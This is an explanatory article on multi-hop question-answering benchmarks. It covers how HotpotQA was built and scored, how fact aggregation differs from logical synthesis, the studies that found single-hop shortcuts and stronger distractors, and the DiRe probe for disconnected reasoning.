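# Telling fact aggregation from logical synthesis in question-answering benchmarks

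## What multi-hop questions ask for

In question answering, a system receives a question in ordinary language, usually with some text to consult, and must return the correct answer. Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The early large benchmarks required only one paragraph per question. In *SQuAD* (2016), for example, a reader could usually answer by matching the question against one sentence of the paragraph that came with it.

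A multi-hop question needs two or more separate pieces of evidence. *Multi-hop Question Answering* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2024) gives the example of asking for the national bird of the country with a negative carbon footprint. One source identifies the country (Bhutan) and another gives its bird (the raven). Each step, usually the lookup of one fact, is called a hop. Researchers write these questions to test whether a system can reason across sources rather than just find one sentence that resembles the question. A good score is evidence of this ability only if the questions require it, and questions that look similar can require very different things.

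### HotpotQA

*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI research agents, describes HotpotQA as one of the earliest and most widely used multi-hop benchmarks. To collect its 112,779 questions, Yang, Qi and colleagues (*HotpotQA*, 2018) started from the hyperlinks in Wikipedia. A link from the opening paragraph of one article to another article usually reflects some relation between their subjects, so they drew pairs of linked articles, showed the two opening paragraphs to paid crowd workers, and asked for a question that needed both. The workers also marked the sentences that supported the answer, called supporting facts.

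One of the resulting questions asks for the former band of the member of the rock band Mother Love Bone who died just before its album "Apple" was released. The paragraph about Mother Love Bone identifies the member as Andrew Wood. A second paragraph, about an album by the band Malfunkshun, mentions Wood as the band's lead singer. Five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs are supporting facts. Yang and colleagues call Wood the bridge entity, because the question does not name him and a reader needs his name to get from one paragraph to the other. Questions of this kind are bridge questions.

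The other type is the comparison question. Yang and colleagues compiled 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains, and had workers write questions comparing two items from the same list. One example asks whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. They saw early on that some comparison questions can be answered from one article, as when the article on Iron Maiden is enough to tell which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC comes from the UK. So they added yes/no questions that need both articles, such as whether the two bands come from the same country. They aimed to collect three bridge questions for every comparison question.

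HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the system receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the paragraphs the question writer used, and the other eight are distractors that share vocabulary with the question but are not needed to answer it. In the full-wiki setting, the system receives no paragraphs and has to search the opening paragraphs of every Wikipedia article, more than five million in total.

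Yang and colleagues wanted hard questions in the test sets, and they defined hardness by a model's failure. They first set aside 18,089 questions from workers who mostly wrote questions that one paragraph could answer. A model of the day answered 60% of the rest correctly and with high confidence, and these went into the training data. The test questions come from what remained. The filter hardly changed the share of multi-hop questions, which by their own manual check was 93.3% among those the model had answered correctly and confidently and 92.0% among the hard ones. Whether a question is difficult for a model is therefore separate from whether it needs several steps. Question writers who want to control the number and kind of steps have to build them in, for instance by starting from a logical query.

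### Exact match and F1

HotpotQA uses the two scores that SQuAD had used. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of words in the given answer that also occur in the correct one) with recall (the share of words in the correct answer that the given one contains):

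F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough". *SQuAD* mentions this pair as a typical harmless mismatch. Without "the", the correct answer has four words. Both words of the system's answer are among them, so precision is 2/2 = 1 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, which researchers usually write as 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. Exact match is 0.

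If the correct answer is "Fort Richardson, California" and the system returns "Fort Richardson, Alaska", two of the three words in each answer match, so F1 is 67 even though the place is wrong. An F1 of 67 over a whole benchmark therefore does not mean that the system got 67% of the questions right.

In 2018 the baseline model of Yang and colleagues reached an F1 of 59 in the distractor setting and 34 in the full-wiki setting, while crowd workers reached 91 on a sample of 1,000 questions. Yang and colleagues also scored whether the model could identify the sentences that support the answer. In the distractor setting it answered 45% of the test questions exactly correctly, but for only 12% did it also choose exactly the right set of sentences. Although some of that gap is noise, because crowd workers often disagree about which sentences count, a right answer did not usually come with the intended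 evidence.

### Three demands

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) uses "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" as an example of a comparison question. One source gives Conan Doyle's birth year as 1859, another gives Lively's as 1933, and the earlier year gives the answer. A reader can look up the two dates in either order because neither lookup depends on the other. This is fact aggregation, which means gathering facts that sources state and combining them by selecting, listing or comparing. Another common form is the intersection. To find the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra", one can list the former Pirates, list the people with that nickname, and see who is on both lists.

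"Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires a chained lookup, in which each step after the first depends on the previous answer. The reader must first find that Steven Spielberg directed the film, then that he was born in Cincinnati.

Yang and colleagues found some evidence that this difference matters in practice. When their baseline model had to search all of Wikipedia instead of ten paragraphs, its F1 fell from 59 to 30 on bridge questions but only from 55 to 51 on comparison questions. They attribute the contrast to search, because a comparison question usually names both of its subjects, so a search engine can find both articles from the question alone. With a bridge question about the director of *Jaws*, the article on Spielberg may share almost no words with the question.

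Once the facts are known, though, neither kind of question leaves much to do. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, tested 40 crowd workers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another benchmark built from Wikipedia. When workers were given a multi-hop question along with its single-hop sub-questions and their answers, they got the final answer right 97.3% of the time and took about nine seconds. When they had to answer a single sub-question from the paragraphs, they were right 84.1% of the time and took more than two minutes. The study used only a handful of questions per task, but the large gap suggests that, for people at least, most of the work in such questions is reading.

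Logical synthesis means deriving, by rules of inference, a conclusion that no single source states. Eligibility for a public benefit is a good case, because the rules, their exceptions and the facts about the applicant tend to be in different places. Consider three invented documents:

- A town's transport policy: "Residents may have a free travel pass from the age of 66."
- A staff circular, which lists every exception to the policy: "Anyone with ten or more years in the fire service may have the travel pass six years before the general age."
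- A personnel record: "Ana Lind, aged 61, resident in the town, served in the fire service for 14 years."

May Ana Lind have a pass now? Fourteen years is more than ten, so the exception covers her and lowers the general age of 66 by six years, to 60. She lives in the town and is 61, so the answer is yes. None of the documents contains that answer, and no two of them are enough to work it out. The circular and the record show that she may claim early, but they don't give the general age. The policy and the circular contain nothing about her. With only the policy and the record, a careful reader would wrongly answer no, because 61 is less than 66.

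This example differs from the other two because a reader may not notice that a document is missing. A reader without the source for Lively's birth date knows that something is missing, but a reader without the circular finds no sign of a gap in the remaining two documents and can reason from them without error. Rules of this kind are defeasible, meaning that they apply unless an exception applies, as *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) says of statutes. Adding a document can therefore reverse a conclusion that the earlier documents supported.

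Real regulations work the same way. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) turns a school admission rule into a logic program. A pupil gets a place if they meet the requirement and no exception holds. One exception covers pupils from non-bilingual public schools who want the bilingual section of an English-language bilingual school but have no proof of their English. If the program cannot prove an exception, it treats that exception as absent.

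Anyone who writes such questions has to decide how to treat missing facts. If Lind's record did not mention her work history, would the answer be "no" or "impossible to tell"? In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, an audit of nine benchmarks that apply written policies to cases, Xiao and Cai (2026) hold that a single correct decision is justified only when the policy and the case together determine it. This is why the circular in the example has to list every exception. When facts are missing, the right answer may be conditional, as in the questions about UK government policies that Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021) wrote for *ConditionalQA*. For example, a widow who asks whether she can get help with funeral costs is told "yes" on condition that she is arranging a funeral in the UK, because she hasn't mentioned whether she is.

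Yes/no questions are also easy to guess. The best model that Sun and colleagues tried in 2021 got 64.9% of their yes/no questions right, while always answering "yes" would have got 62.2%. Asking from what age Lind may have the pass would be a better test than asking whether she may have it now. The answer, 60, is also in none of the documents, and it is harder to guess.

### Disputed borders

The boundaries between these three categories are not always clear. A chained lookup is itself a simple inference. From "Spielberg directed *Jaws*" and "Spielberg was born in Cincinnati" it follows that the director of *Jaws* was born in Cincinnati, though neither source says so. It differs from the travel pass example because the word "Cincinnati" appears in a source, and the inference only identifies it as the word to copy. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) makes a similar observation about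 HotpotQA, describing its answers as "primarily extractive". But not every HotpotQA answer can be copied from a source. One question is whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. No source contains the "yes", so a reader has to count the names in two lists and compare the totals. Most people would still call this aggregation, but it is hard to say how long such a calculation could get before it became something else.

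A question can also require inference without any hops, so the number of hops doesn't measure how much inference a question needs. Mavi and colleagues give the example of a text in which B's father is C "and her mother is A", and a question about the daughter of A. The answer is in one short sentence, but the reader has to infer from "her" that B is female, and then from "her mother is A" that B is A's daughter.

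Researchers also disagree on what to count. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, concede that the definition of a hop is "ambiguous in itself", since it can mean a move between documents in one benchmark and between paragraphs of a single document in another. Their formal definition requires only that more than one piece of context, taken together, entail the answer, which covers all three kinds of question above. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) ties each hop to a different document, however much the system extracts from it. In 2022 Mavi and colleagues described multi-step reasoning as a series of conclusions, each a necessary premise for the next. Read strictly, this excludes the question about Conan Doyle and Lively, because neither birth date is a premise for the other. By 2024 they had loosened the wording to a premise for "some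 other conclusion", which includes the comparison.

"Synthesis" is used even more loosely. For Su and colleagues, it can mean filling in the final answer from given sub-answers, the nine-second task. Shi and colleagues say multi-hop question answering needs only "minimal synthesis", and reserve the fuller sense for systems that write reports from conflicting evidence. In *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis*, Paul, Murphy and colleagues (2026) use the word for gathering information from many sources and drawing insights from it, whether or not this involves formal inference. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) present an influential test for reasoning that skips the connection between facts. They admit that the definition of meaningful synthesis is "somewhat subjective", because it depends on the facts and the question. They settled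 for a minimum that they could measure, connected reasoning, in which what a system learns from one supporting fact affects how it selects and uses another.

Ordinary readers also find these distinctions hard to see. Crowd workers in a study by Su and colleagues had seen examples of single-hop and multi-hop questions in four earlier tasks, but when asked to tell the two apart, they were right only 67.9% of the time.

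### What a high score supports

The distinction matters because people use benchmark scores to decide what to trust a system with. Suppose a town wants software to handle applications for travel passes. A high score on comparison questions suggests that the software can find stated facts and compare them, and a high score on chained lookups suggests that it can use one result to search for the next. Neither score gives much reason to think that it will find a staff circular that overrides the policy, or apply the circular correctly if it does. Only questions that require applying rules and exceptions test that directly.

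A correct answer is not enough to support even the narrower conclusions. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that researchers often credit better reasoning for gains that may come from better retrieval, memorization or task-specific tricks. Min and colleagues showed in 2019 that a model reading one paragraph at a time could nearly match the best systems on HotpotQA. Newer models can also answer many of its questions without all the evidence. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested three models from mid-2026 on 300 HotpotQA questions. With all the evidence present, the models answered 81.2% correctly on average. When the supporting sentences were removed from one of the needed articles, they still answered 69.7% correctly. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text made no difference. The models may have remembered the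 answer from training, found it elsewhere in the text, or picked up on a surface cue. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot show what happens inside a model, but it does show that most correct answers on HotpotQA are not evidence that the model needed both articles.

Questions that require logical synthesis are also vulnerable to errors in the answer key, because someone has to derive it. Anyone can check "Cincinnati" against a biography, but the correct tax bill for an invented household comes from a program someone wrote. Xiao and Cai found that the program behind one tax benchmark, RuleArena Tax, skipped an instruction to enter zero wherever a certain subtraction came out negative. Restoring that step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, so a model that had followed the tax form correctly could have lost points.

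## Why many multi-hop questions can be answered in one hop

A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without a step the question writer intended. In 2019, three research groups looked for shortcuts in HotpotQA. By their various measures, about half or more of its bridge questions had one. Two of the groups also tried to remove the shortcuts by using better distractors, with mixed success.

### A model that reads one paragraph at a time

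Min and colleagues built a model that could not combine paragraphs and measured how well it answered the questions. The model used BERT, a language model from 2018, to read the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it scored four possibilities: the answer is a piece of the paragraph's text, the answer is "yes", the answer is "no", or the paragraph does not contain the answer. It also picked out the piece of text most likely to be the answer. It then chose the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score and returned the answer it had found there.

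This model reached an F1 of 67.08 in the distractor setting. The best system on the HotpotQA leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.76, and several systems designed for multi-hop reasoning scored between 66 and 70. The comparison is a little rough because Min and colleagues tested their model on the validation questions, while the leaderboard uses a hidden test set. But one baseline's scores on the two sets differed by less than a point.

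One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The reader is meant to learn from a paragraph about the Lomako Forest Reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, that the animal is the bonobo, and then from a paragraph about the bonobo that it was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee. The other eight paragraphs describe places, such as a nature reserve in northern France and a national park in Guadeloupe, so only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. A reader can skip the first hop by looking for the expected type of answer, an animal's former name, and find the pygmy chimpanzee without learning what the reserve protects.

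The distractors are weak because Yang and colleagues chose them by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. For this question, the search returned paragraphs about reserves because they contain "Réserve Naturelle". A useful distractor would have been about another animal with a former name, but such a paragraph shares almost no words with the question.

Min and colleagues tested how well their model could answer using the answer type alone by cutting each question down to five words, starting from the question word. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name". F1 fell only from 67.08 to 52.13, although most of the shortened questions no longer identified what they were about.

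### Which questions need both paragraphs

People can use the same shortcuts. Min and colleagues gave graduate students in language processing 200 bridge questions, each with the paragraph that contained the answer and the eight distractors, but not the other needed paragraph. The students reached an F1 of 82.06, compared with 87.37 for a different group who saw all ten paragraphs.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account:

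| Kind of question | Share | Example | Could better distractors make it multi-hop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor? | It already is: the distractors mention other universities |
| Weak distractors | 35% | What government position did the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? | Yes |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | No: the company had one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary |
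| Single-hop as written | 8% | When did Poison release the album "Shut Up, Make Love"? | No: one sentence contains everything |

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. Because the sample had only 100 questions, the true share of multi-hop questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 36%. The two results are also harder to reconcile than they seem, because if a quarter of bridge questions need both paragraphs, students with one missing should have lost more than five points. Some probably guessed well, since a question about a university's city may leave only two or three cities to choose from, and some may have known the answer.

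Comparison questions were harder to answer in one hop. Min and colleagues sorted them with automatic rules. In 45% of them, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, the reader always needs both paragraphs. The single-paragraph model reached an F1 of 54.46 on these, which is close to chance because most comparison questions have only two possible answers. In another 36%, one paragraph may be enough, depending on the facts. For example, if *Hot Rod* were not a magazine, that alone would settle whether *Hot Rod* and *The Memory of Our People* are both magazines. The model scored 56.16 on this group. It scored 70.54 on the 17% that one paragraph can always settle, such as which of two writers was from England.

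The questions that most reliably required both sources were often fact-aggregation questions. The bridge questions, which Yang and colleagues meant as chained lookups, were easier to answer from one source. A test can therefore make a system read every source without requiring it to use one finding to interpret another.

### Reading one sentence, or nothing

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, ran a similar test with single sentences. Their two models scored every sentence separately against the question and chose the one most likely to contain the answer. The stronger model picked a correct sentence for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. On WikiHop, another benchmark built from linked Wikipedia articles, it succeeded 66.1% of the time.

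One example question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A reader is supposed to learn from one sentence that the family runs the Oberoi Group, and then find the group's head office. But the sentence that places the head office in Delhi also contains "Oberoi" and "hotel company", so it best matches the question even if the reader knows nothing about the family. The cue here is shared wording rather than the type of the answer.

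Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the right answer, because a sentence may contain several possible answers, such as the names of several cities. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that their method may overstate what a single-hop system could do on HotpotQA, though they think such cases are a minority.

Multiple-choice questions turned out to be even weaker tests. WikiHop supplies a list of candidate answers with each question. Chen and Durrett found that a model given only the question and the candidates chose correctly 59.7% of the time. One published system that also read the documents scored 56.0%, and the best in their comparison scored 64.8%. In one question about a person's employer, the only candidate that could employ anyone was the National Autonomous University of Mexico. They then turned HotpotQA into a ten-option test by adding nine random entities from the documents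 to each correct answer. A model without the documents scored 68.0%, and the better of two models trained on the same format with the documents scored 70.0%. Random options are easy to rule out, so a careful test writer could make a harder test, but a score near 70% on this one is not evidence that a model read the documents.

### Trying to repair the questions

If weak distractors cause the problem, stronger ones might fix it. Min and colleagues took the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs most similar in wording to each question and kept the eight that their single-paragraph model ranked highest. Fewer than 10% of these were among the original distractors. With the new distractors, the model's F1 dropped from 67.08 to 46.84. When they also required each distractor to be about the same type of thing as the needed paragraphs, it dropped to 40.73.

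Retraining the single-paragraph model on distractors chosen the new way brought its F1 back up to 60.10 (58.42 with matching types). The recovery is more informative than the drop because this model cannot connect paragraphs however much it is trained, so it must have found other single-paragraph cues. Some of these cues may have been side effects of how the new distractors were chosen, since the retrained model scored only 59.12 on the original distractors. Adding more distractors didn't solve the problem either, as the single-paragraph model still reached 53.12 when the two needed paragraphs were among 500 others.

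Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, wrote distractors to order. They had checked 50 bridge questions and found that in 26 a reader could go straight to the answer by matching a few words. One question asks where the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer has its headquarters. The company is Tata Consultancy Services and the answer is Mumbai, but no distractor mentions a headquarters at all, so a search for that word is enough. Their method, AddDoc, goes as follows:

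1. Copy the paragraph that contains the answer and replace the answer with a similar one. Mumbai becomes Delhi.
2. Replace the name that links this paragraph to the other needed one, so that the copy does not contradict the right answer. Tata Consultancy Services becomes Valencia Street Circuit, a title picked at random.
3. Add a genuine paragraph with that same title, because a title that appears only once could give the fake away.

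The new paragraphs replace old distractors. The resulting text is implausible, since it describes an Indian IT company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited, with headquarters in Delhi. But a model that looks only for a headquarters now finds two cities, and only Warrier's paragraph shows which company matters.

With four such fakes per answer paragraph, the exact-match score of their baseline fell from 42.32 to 26.67. In 96.3% of the cases where a previously correct answer became wrong, the new answer included text from a fake. This is good evidence that the baseline had been matching words, because general confusion would have produced more varied mistakes. Training on fakes raised the score to 37.65, and to 44.65 when the model was also trained to mark the supporting sentences. Unlike the model of Min and colleagues, this baseline could see all the paragraphs together, so it may have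 learned to check the link between them, but the scores are also consistent with it having learned to recognize the fakes.

Some questions can be answered in one hop whatever distractor paragraphs are added, unless a distractor contradicts the paragraph that has the answer. For example, one question asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single sentence about *The Babadook* mentions both the debut and the producers.

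### A property of the question and its evidence

The Corliss Archer question appears in both papers, with opposite assessments. Jiang and Bansal consider it well designed because its last step asks only for a "government position", which gives a reader few words to match, and a distractor about someone else in government would block the shortcut. Min and colleagues list it as a question with a shortcut, because only one actress in its ten actual paragraphs held a government position.

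Both assessments are right, because whether a question needs several hops depends on the evidence supplied with it as well as on its wording. Wikipedia covers many actresses who have held government positions, so the question about an actress's government position may need two hops when the evidence is all of Wikipedia. The single-paragraph model did worse in this full-wiki setting, with an F1 of about 38 against 48.87 for the best system. Much of the shortfall came from search, though. The bonobo question, for instance, does not contain the word "bonobo", which makes the relevant paragraph harder to find.

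This also explains why estimates of how much of HotpotQA is multi-hop differ so widely. In *HopWeaver*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge samples from several benchmarks. The models rated 92.8% of HotpotQA's bridge questions as truly multi-hop, which is close to what Yang and colleagues found in their 2018 manual check but far from Min and colleagues' 27%. The models assessed whether a question involves information from more than one document, while Min and colleagues asked whether a reader could do without one of them. A question can easily pass the first test and fail the second. The second matters more for interpreting a score, because a system can skip any document it doesn't need.

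### Large language models and false chains

The 2019 models were trained on HotpotQA, so they could learn its regularities, whereas large language models usually get a few examples at most. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) ran AddDoc on three open models, Mixtral and two sizes of Llama-2, and none performed worse. The smaller Llama-2's F1 rose slightly, from 50.3 to 51.7.

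Bhuiya and colleagues then built more careful misleading paragraphs. One HotpotQA question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. The researchers split the question into its two steps, changed "home" to "playoff" in the first, and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs that answer the altered question. In one, the team plays playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and in the other, that arena has 4,500 seats. Together the paragraphs lead to a wrong answer, which only the word "home" in the original question rules out.

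When two or four of the ten paragraphs were fake, GPT-3.5's average F1 fell from 77.2 to 52.7. With four fakes, it fell from 78.5 to 43.1, a relative loss of 45%. Bhuiya and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 250 questions, and its F1 fell from 91.1 to 77.0 with four fakes.

However, a model that answers "4,500" has followed two hops instead of taking a shortcut. It went from the team to an arena and from the arena to its seating capacity, but overlooked a condition on the way. The experiment's results support this reading for most of the models. Fake paragraphs that linked up into a chain lowered the smaller Llama-2's score by 15.2 points, while unlinked ones lowered it by 7.0. An older kind of model trained on HotpotQA had its largest drop in score when all the fakes imitated the paragraph with the answer, as one would expect from word matching. GPT-3.5 was an exception, since linked and unlinked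 fakes lowered its score about equally.

Some of the loss may also reflect questions that are hard for anyone. Bhuiya and colleagues gave five people 49 of the questions, along with only the relevant lines of the real and fake paragraphs. The participants were right 70.6% of the time on average, and 84.6% when the researchers combined their votes. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the fakes are not a problem for people, but no group answered the same questions without the fakes, so we can't tell how much the fakes lowered people's accuracy.

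Answer-type matching also persists. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, asked a language model which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in and gave it a paragraph about the city of Greenfield, the seat of Hancock County. The model correctly answered "Hancock County", but when asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. It had apparently picked the only county in the text.

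Yun and colleagues also measured how much false chains lower newer models' scores. They started from MuSiQue, a benchmark made by linking single-hop questions, replaced the facts with invented ones so that memory would not help, and added one false chain for each hop. Given only the needed paragraphs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an exact-match score of 59.08. The invented facts lowered it to 50.86, and the false chains lowered it only about three more points, to 47.74. The false chains lowered the score of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 5.5 points.

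Tao and colleagues found a clear difference between generations of models in 2026. They rewrote MuSiQue questions with invented names and gave each step a competing path. In their illustration, a man's son wrote a manuscript that is on display in one museum, and his nephew wrote another that is on display in a second museum, so a reader has to keep track of which relative the question is about. On 73 questions, the average accuracy was:

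| Models | Original questions | Rewritten, no competing paths | Rewritten, with competing paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 | 65.5% | 58.8% | 19.5% |
| Three models from mid-2026 | 94.9% | 93.0% | 82.8% |

GPT-4o alone fell from 71.2% to 16.4%. The sample is small, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The newer models also did well on 300 of the questions that Bhuiya and colleagues modified in 2024, answering 87.8% correctly with two fake paragraphs present. There is no score for the same questions without the fake paragraphs, but they could have lowered accuracy by at most 12.2 points.

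Competing paths may still matter more in long texts. *REALHOP* includes 216 questions about documents of roughly 11,000 to 575,000 tokens, with competing paths spread through them. Claude Opus 5 answered 82.6% correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%, and the other 14 models between 26% and 55%. Tao and colleagues did not separate the effect of competing paths from that of length in these results. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) filled long inputs with varying proportions of hard distractors and easy filler, such as the repeated sentence "The grass is green." Across several models and four benchmarks, including HotpotQA, the first 10% of hard distractors caused a disproportionate share of the drop in performance. A few well-chosen distractors may therefore be more useful to a question writer than hundreds of loosely related paragraphs.

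A model that resists distractors may still not need all the evidence. On the 2024 questions with the fakes, Tao and colleagues removed one needed paragraph and left the fakes in place, and accuracy fell from 87.8% to 44.8%. A similar removal on ordinary HotpotQA questions had lowered the same models' accuracy by less than 12 points. The two samples contain different questions, but the larger drop suggests that the false chains blocked many of the shortcuts. The models still answered nearly half of the questions correctly with part of the intended chain missing.

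## Withholding evidence to detect disconnected reasoning

The single-paragraph models of 2019 showed that a system could score well on HotpotQA without connecting any paragraphs. A system that reads all ten paragraphs together might take the same shortcuts, but its correct answers don't reveal whether it did. Trivedi and colleagues estimate how much any model relies on such shortcuts by withholding part of the evidence and checking whether the model still succeeds.

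Disconnected reasoning means reaching the answer by handling subsets of the supporting facts separately, without using one to select or interpret another. The DiRe (disconnected reasoning) probe tests for this and works on any benchmark with labeled supporting facts.

### Splitting the evidence

One of their examples asks which country became independent when the Cold War began. The supplied text contains one fact dating the start of the Cold War to 1947 and another dating India's independence to the same year. A reader who connects the two takes the year from the first and uses it to find the second. But only one fact in the text mentions the Cold War, and only one dates a country's independence, so a model can find both by matching words and answer "India" without comparing the years.

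The probe exposes such a model as follows:

1. Split the supporting facts into two parts. With two facts there is only one way to do this.
2. Run the model on the text without the Cold War fact, leaving everything else in place. A model that matches words still sees one country with a date of independence, and confidently answers "India".
3. Run the model on the text without the India fact. Now no country has a date of independence, so the model returns something else, with less confidence.
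4. Combine the two outputs mechanically. For the answer, keep the more confident one. For the supporting facts, pool those that the model picked in either run.
5. Compare the result with the right output.

The combined answer is "India", although the model never saw both facts at once. If it marked one fact in each run, the two marked facts together are also the correct pair. A model that compared the years would have had no year to look for in step 2, so it would have had no reason to be confident about India.

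Formally, let Q be the question, C the text supplied with it and F the supporting facts within C. A model M meets the DiRe condition on the question if F can be divided into two non-empty parts, F₁ and F₂, with no fact in both, such that

combine( M(Q, C \ F₂), M(Q, C \ F₁) ) = the right output

where C \ F₂ is the text with the facts in F₂ removed. If the model gives answer a₁ with confidence s₁ in one run and a₂ with confidence s₂ in the other, the combination is whichever answer has the higher confidence. For supporting facts it is the union of the two sets. Meeting the condition is the bad outcome, because it means that the model did not need the parts together.

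Questions that need more facts can be split in more ways. Each of n facts can go into either part, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements. Half of these are duplicates, because swapping the two parts changes nothing, and one of the rest has an empty part. That leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 splits, which is one for two facts, three for three and seven for four.

A model that succeeds on any one split of the supporting facts counts as using disconnected reasoning on that question. Suppose a question has three supporting facts, and a model properly connects the first two but finds the third by its wording. The model fails on any split that separates the first two facts, so only the split that keeps them together reveals the shortcut. However, questions with more facts have more splits, which gives a model more chances to succeed by luck.

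### How much of the score remains

Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to HotpotQA in the distractor setting, where each question needs two paragraphs and so has one split. They tested XLNet, a 2019 language model that can read all ten paragraphs together, and their own version of the much simpler 2018 baseline. For each question they took the lower of the model's ordinary score and its probe score, so that success on the probe did not count if the model failed with the full text. They subtracted this lower score from the ordinary score to estimate how much of the ordinary score came from connecting facts.

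XLNet had an ordinary answer F1 of 71.9. It could reach 54.4 of those points by disconnected reasoning, which left 17.5 for connecting the paragraphs. The baseline had an ordinary F1 of 60.2 but earned about as many points as XLNet by connecting the paragraphs. When the models also had to identify the two needed paragraphs, only 3 points of XLNet's 14-point lead over the baseline came from connecting facts, so most of the apparent progress in multi-hop reasoning was an improvement in disconnected reasoning.

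Models might behave oddly on texts with a paragraph missing because they saw none in training, so Trivedi and colleagues also ran the probe after training the models further on 1% and 5% of its questions. The results hardly changed. The researchers also built a control model, a version of XLNet that, like the model of Min and colleagues, reads one paragraph at a time. It reached an F1 of 67.4 on HotpotQA, and the probe correctly attributed nearly all of that score to disconnected reasoning.

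They did not run the opposite control, with a model known to connect facts, so it is unclear how often the probe wrongly flags such a model. The control model also suggests a simpler estimate. Reading the paragraphs together instead of one at a time gained XLNet only 4.5 points, well below the probe's 17.5. The first figure depends on what a separate model can do without connecting facts, and the second on what XLNet does when part of the text is removed, but neither suggests that XLNet did much connecting.

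Trivedi and colleagues found that a model can also use disconnected reasoning to identify the supporting facts. They trained XLNet on the probe to see how much of the benchmark a model could solve if it specialised in disconnected reasoning. It reached an F1 of up to 91.2 for finding the needed paragraphs and up to 75.7 for the needed sentences, without seeing both paragraphs in one text. So a model that names the right evidence may still have found each piece independently.

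### Asking whether the evidence is complete

If a model does not connect its facts, removing one should not change how it treats the others. Trivedi and colleagues built a second test on this idea, which they call contrastive support sufficiency. In the Cold War example, the word-matching model still selects the fact about India after the Cold War fact is removed. For its second fact, it selects the next best match, which mentions a war that started in 1950. A reader who compares the years sees that 1950 and 1947 don't match and that a fact is missing.

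"Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?" (Trivedi et al., 2020) turns each HotpotQA question into three versions. Two versions each lack one of the two needed paragraphs, and the model must report that the evidence is insufficient. The third has both needed paragraphs but lacks an irrelevant one, so that all three versions have the same number of paragraphs. Here the model must report that the evidence is sufficient and answer the question. If it misjudges any version, it scores zero for the whole question. Otherwise it gets its ordinary score for the third version. A model that always gives the same verdict therefore scores zero. The method extends to questions with more supporting facts, using 2ⁿ − 1 versions for n facts, or 15 for four.

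A model can also cheat on this test by detecting each needed paragraph separately and reporting "sufficient" when both are present. Trivedi and colleagues therefore adapted the probe to this test and again trained XLNet to exploit this shortcut. The answer F1 that XLNet could get by disconnected reasoning was 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new ones.

They also compared their sufficiency test with the fake paragraphs of Jiang and Bansal. When XLNet had to give both the answer and the supporting sentences, it could reach an F1 of 47 by disconnected reasoning on questions with the fakes, but only 36 on questions with the sufficiency test. Using both lowered that score to 33. The sufficiency test is also easier to apply, since it needs no new text, only the removal of paragraphs that someone has already marked.

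Part of such a drop might come from the strict scoring, since a model has to get three things right instead of one. To test this, Trivedi and colleagues made three copies of each question, removed a different irrelevant paragraph from each, and required correct output on all three, which barely changed the scores.

A text may also still be sufficient after a needed paragraph is removed, which makes its "insufficient" label wrong. One question asks whether Greg Costikyan had the same profession as John Dolmayan. With Dolmayan's own paragraph removed, a paragraph about the band System of a Down still lists him on drums. Crowd workers checked one distractor for each of 115 questions and found only two such cases. From this, Trivedi and colleagues estimated that the faulty labels would lower a human reader's score by about 6 points, while the models' scores fell by about 18.

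### Passing without synthesis and failing despite connection

Trivedi and colleagues write that a high score on the sufficiency test suggests the model combined all the facts, but they leave open whether it did so in a meaningful or interesting way.

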